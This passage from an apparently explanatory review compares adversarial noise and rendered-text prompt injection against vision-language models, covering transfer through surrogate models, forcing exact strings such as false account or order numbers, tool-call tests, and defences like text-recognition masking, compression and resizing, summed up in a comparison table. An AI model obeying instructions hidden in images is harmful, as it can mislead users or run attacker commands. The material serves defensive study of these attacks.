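Several features of the comparison worked against the text attack. Most of the target models were small, older models of a kind that can read instructions drawn in an image but don't follow them. The text attack also used a different question from the noise attack. It changed the pictures very little, scoring 98 to 99 on a standard similarity measure where 100 means identical, compared with 71 to 73 for the noise. The letters may have been too small or faint to have much effect.

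The noise also had advantages in this comparison. Yang and colleagues report results from the best surrogate for each victim, which an attacker who doesn't know the victim can't choose. On Qwen2.5-VL, the victim least like the others, the noise averaged 21 per cent even with a surrogate from the same family.

Neither study tested for an exact string, but the tool-call tests by Chen, Tsai and colleagues did. In those tests, legible instructions often produced the exact command, while transferred noise never did. The comparison slightly favors text, because the researchers had refined its wording. Still, these tests come closest to the case of an attacker who needs an exact string, such as an account number.

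### Detection, compression and a comparison

A text recognition program can usually find any text that a model can read, so a service could run one first and cover every word it detects. When Ling and colleagues tried this, it reduced the success of their attack more than their other defences did. But it also hides shop names, road signs and other text the user may want to ask about. On the photograph of the jacket, it would cover both 48913 and the genuine number. Covering only text with suspicious keywords keeps more useful information, but the attack worked more often than when every word was covered. This defence misses harmful text that contains none of those keywords, such as a false order number that looks exactly like a real one.

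Ordinary noise contains no text for a text-recognition program to find. Noise attacks may be easier to detect when they include letter shapes, such as the faint phrases in CoTTA or the words that emerged in Bailey and colleagues' moving patches.

Another obstacle for drawn text is that people may notice it. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a trade-off in which making the text easier to see makes it work more reliably but also makes a person more likely to notice it. Noise can attract less attention even when it changes the image more by numerical measures, because it doesn't spell anything.

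Compression and resizing often make adversarial noise less effective. In Yang and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, noise made using one surrogate model succeeded on four other models 92 per cent of the time on average. That average fell to 9 per cent after JPEG compression and 17 per cent after random resizing and padding. But M-Attack-V2, another noise attack, still worked almost every time on GPT-4o after compression.

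Resizing is the main danger to drawn text because it can make the letters too small to read. If a service shrinks a photograph from 3,000 to 1,000 pixels across, letters 30 pixels high become 10 pixels high, close to the limit of legibility. Diffusion purification stopped noise from forcing a sentence. Zhu expects it to leave the outlines of drawn letters largely intact, but he didn't test this.

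| | Noise | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact strings with the victim's weights; usually only the general meaning without them | Any string the model can read, though it may misread random characters or ignore the text |
| Knowledge needed | The victim's weights for an exact string; surrogate models for a change of meaning | No weights or surrogates; knowing the likely question helps |
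| Transfer to other models | Often good for meaning, very poor for exact strings | Good for reading; whether a model acts on the text varies widely |
| Visibility to people | Hard to notice at 8/255 and fairly hard at 16/255 | Readable, unless the text is very small or faint; it can pass as part of the scene |
| Resizing and compression | Often fatal, unless the attack prepares for them | Mostly harmless while the letters stay above about 10 pixels |
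| Detection by text recognition | Nothing to find, unless the noise contains letter shapes | Easy to find, but hard to tell from harmless text |
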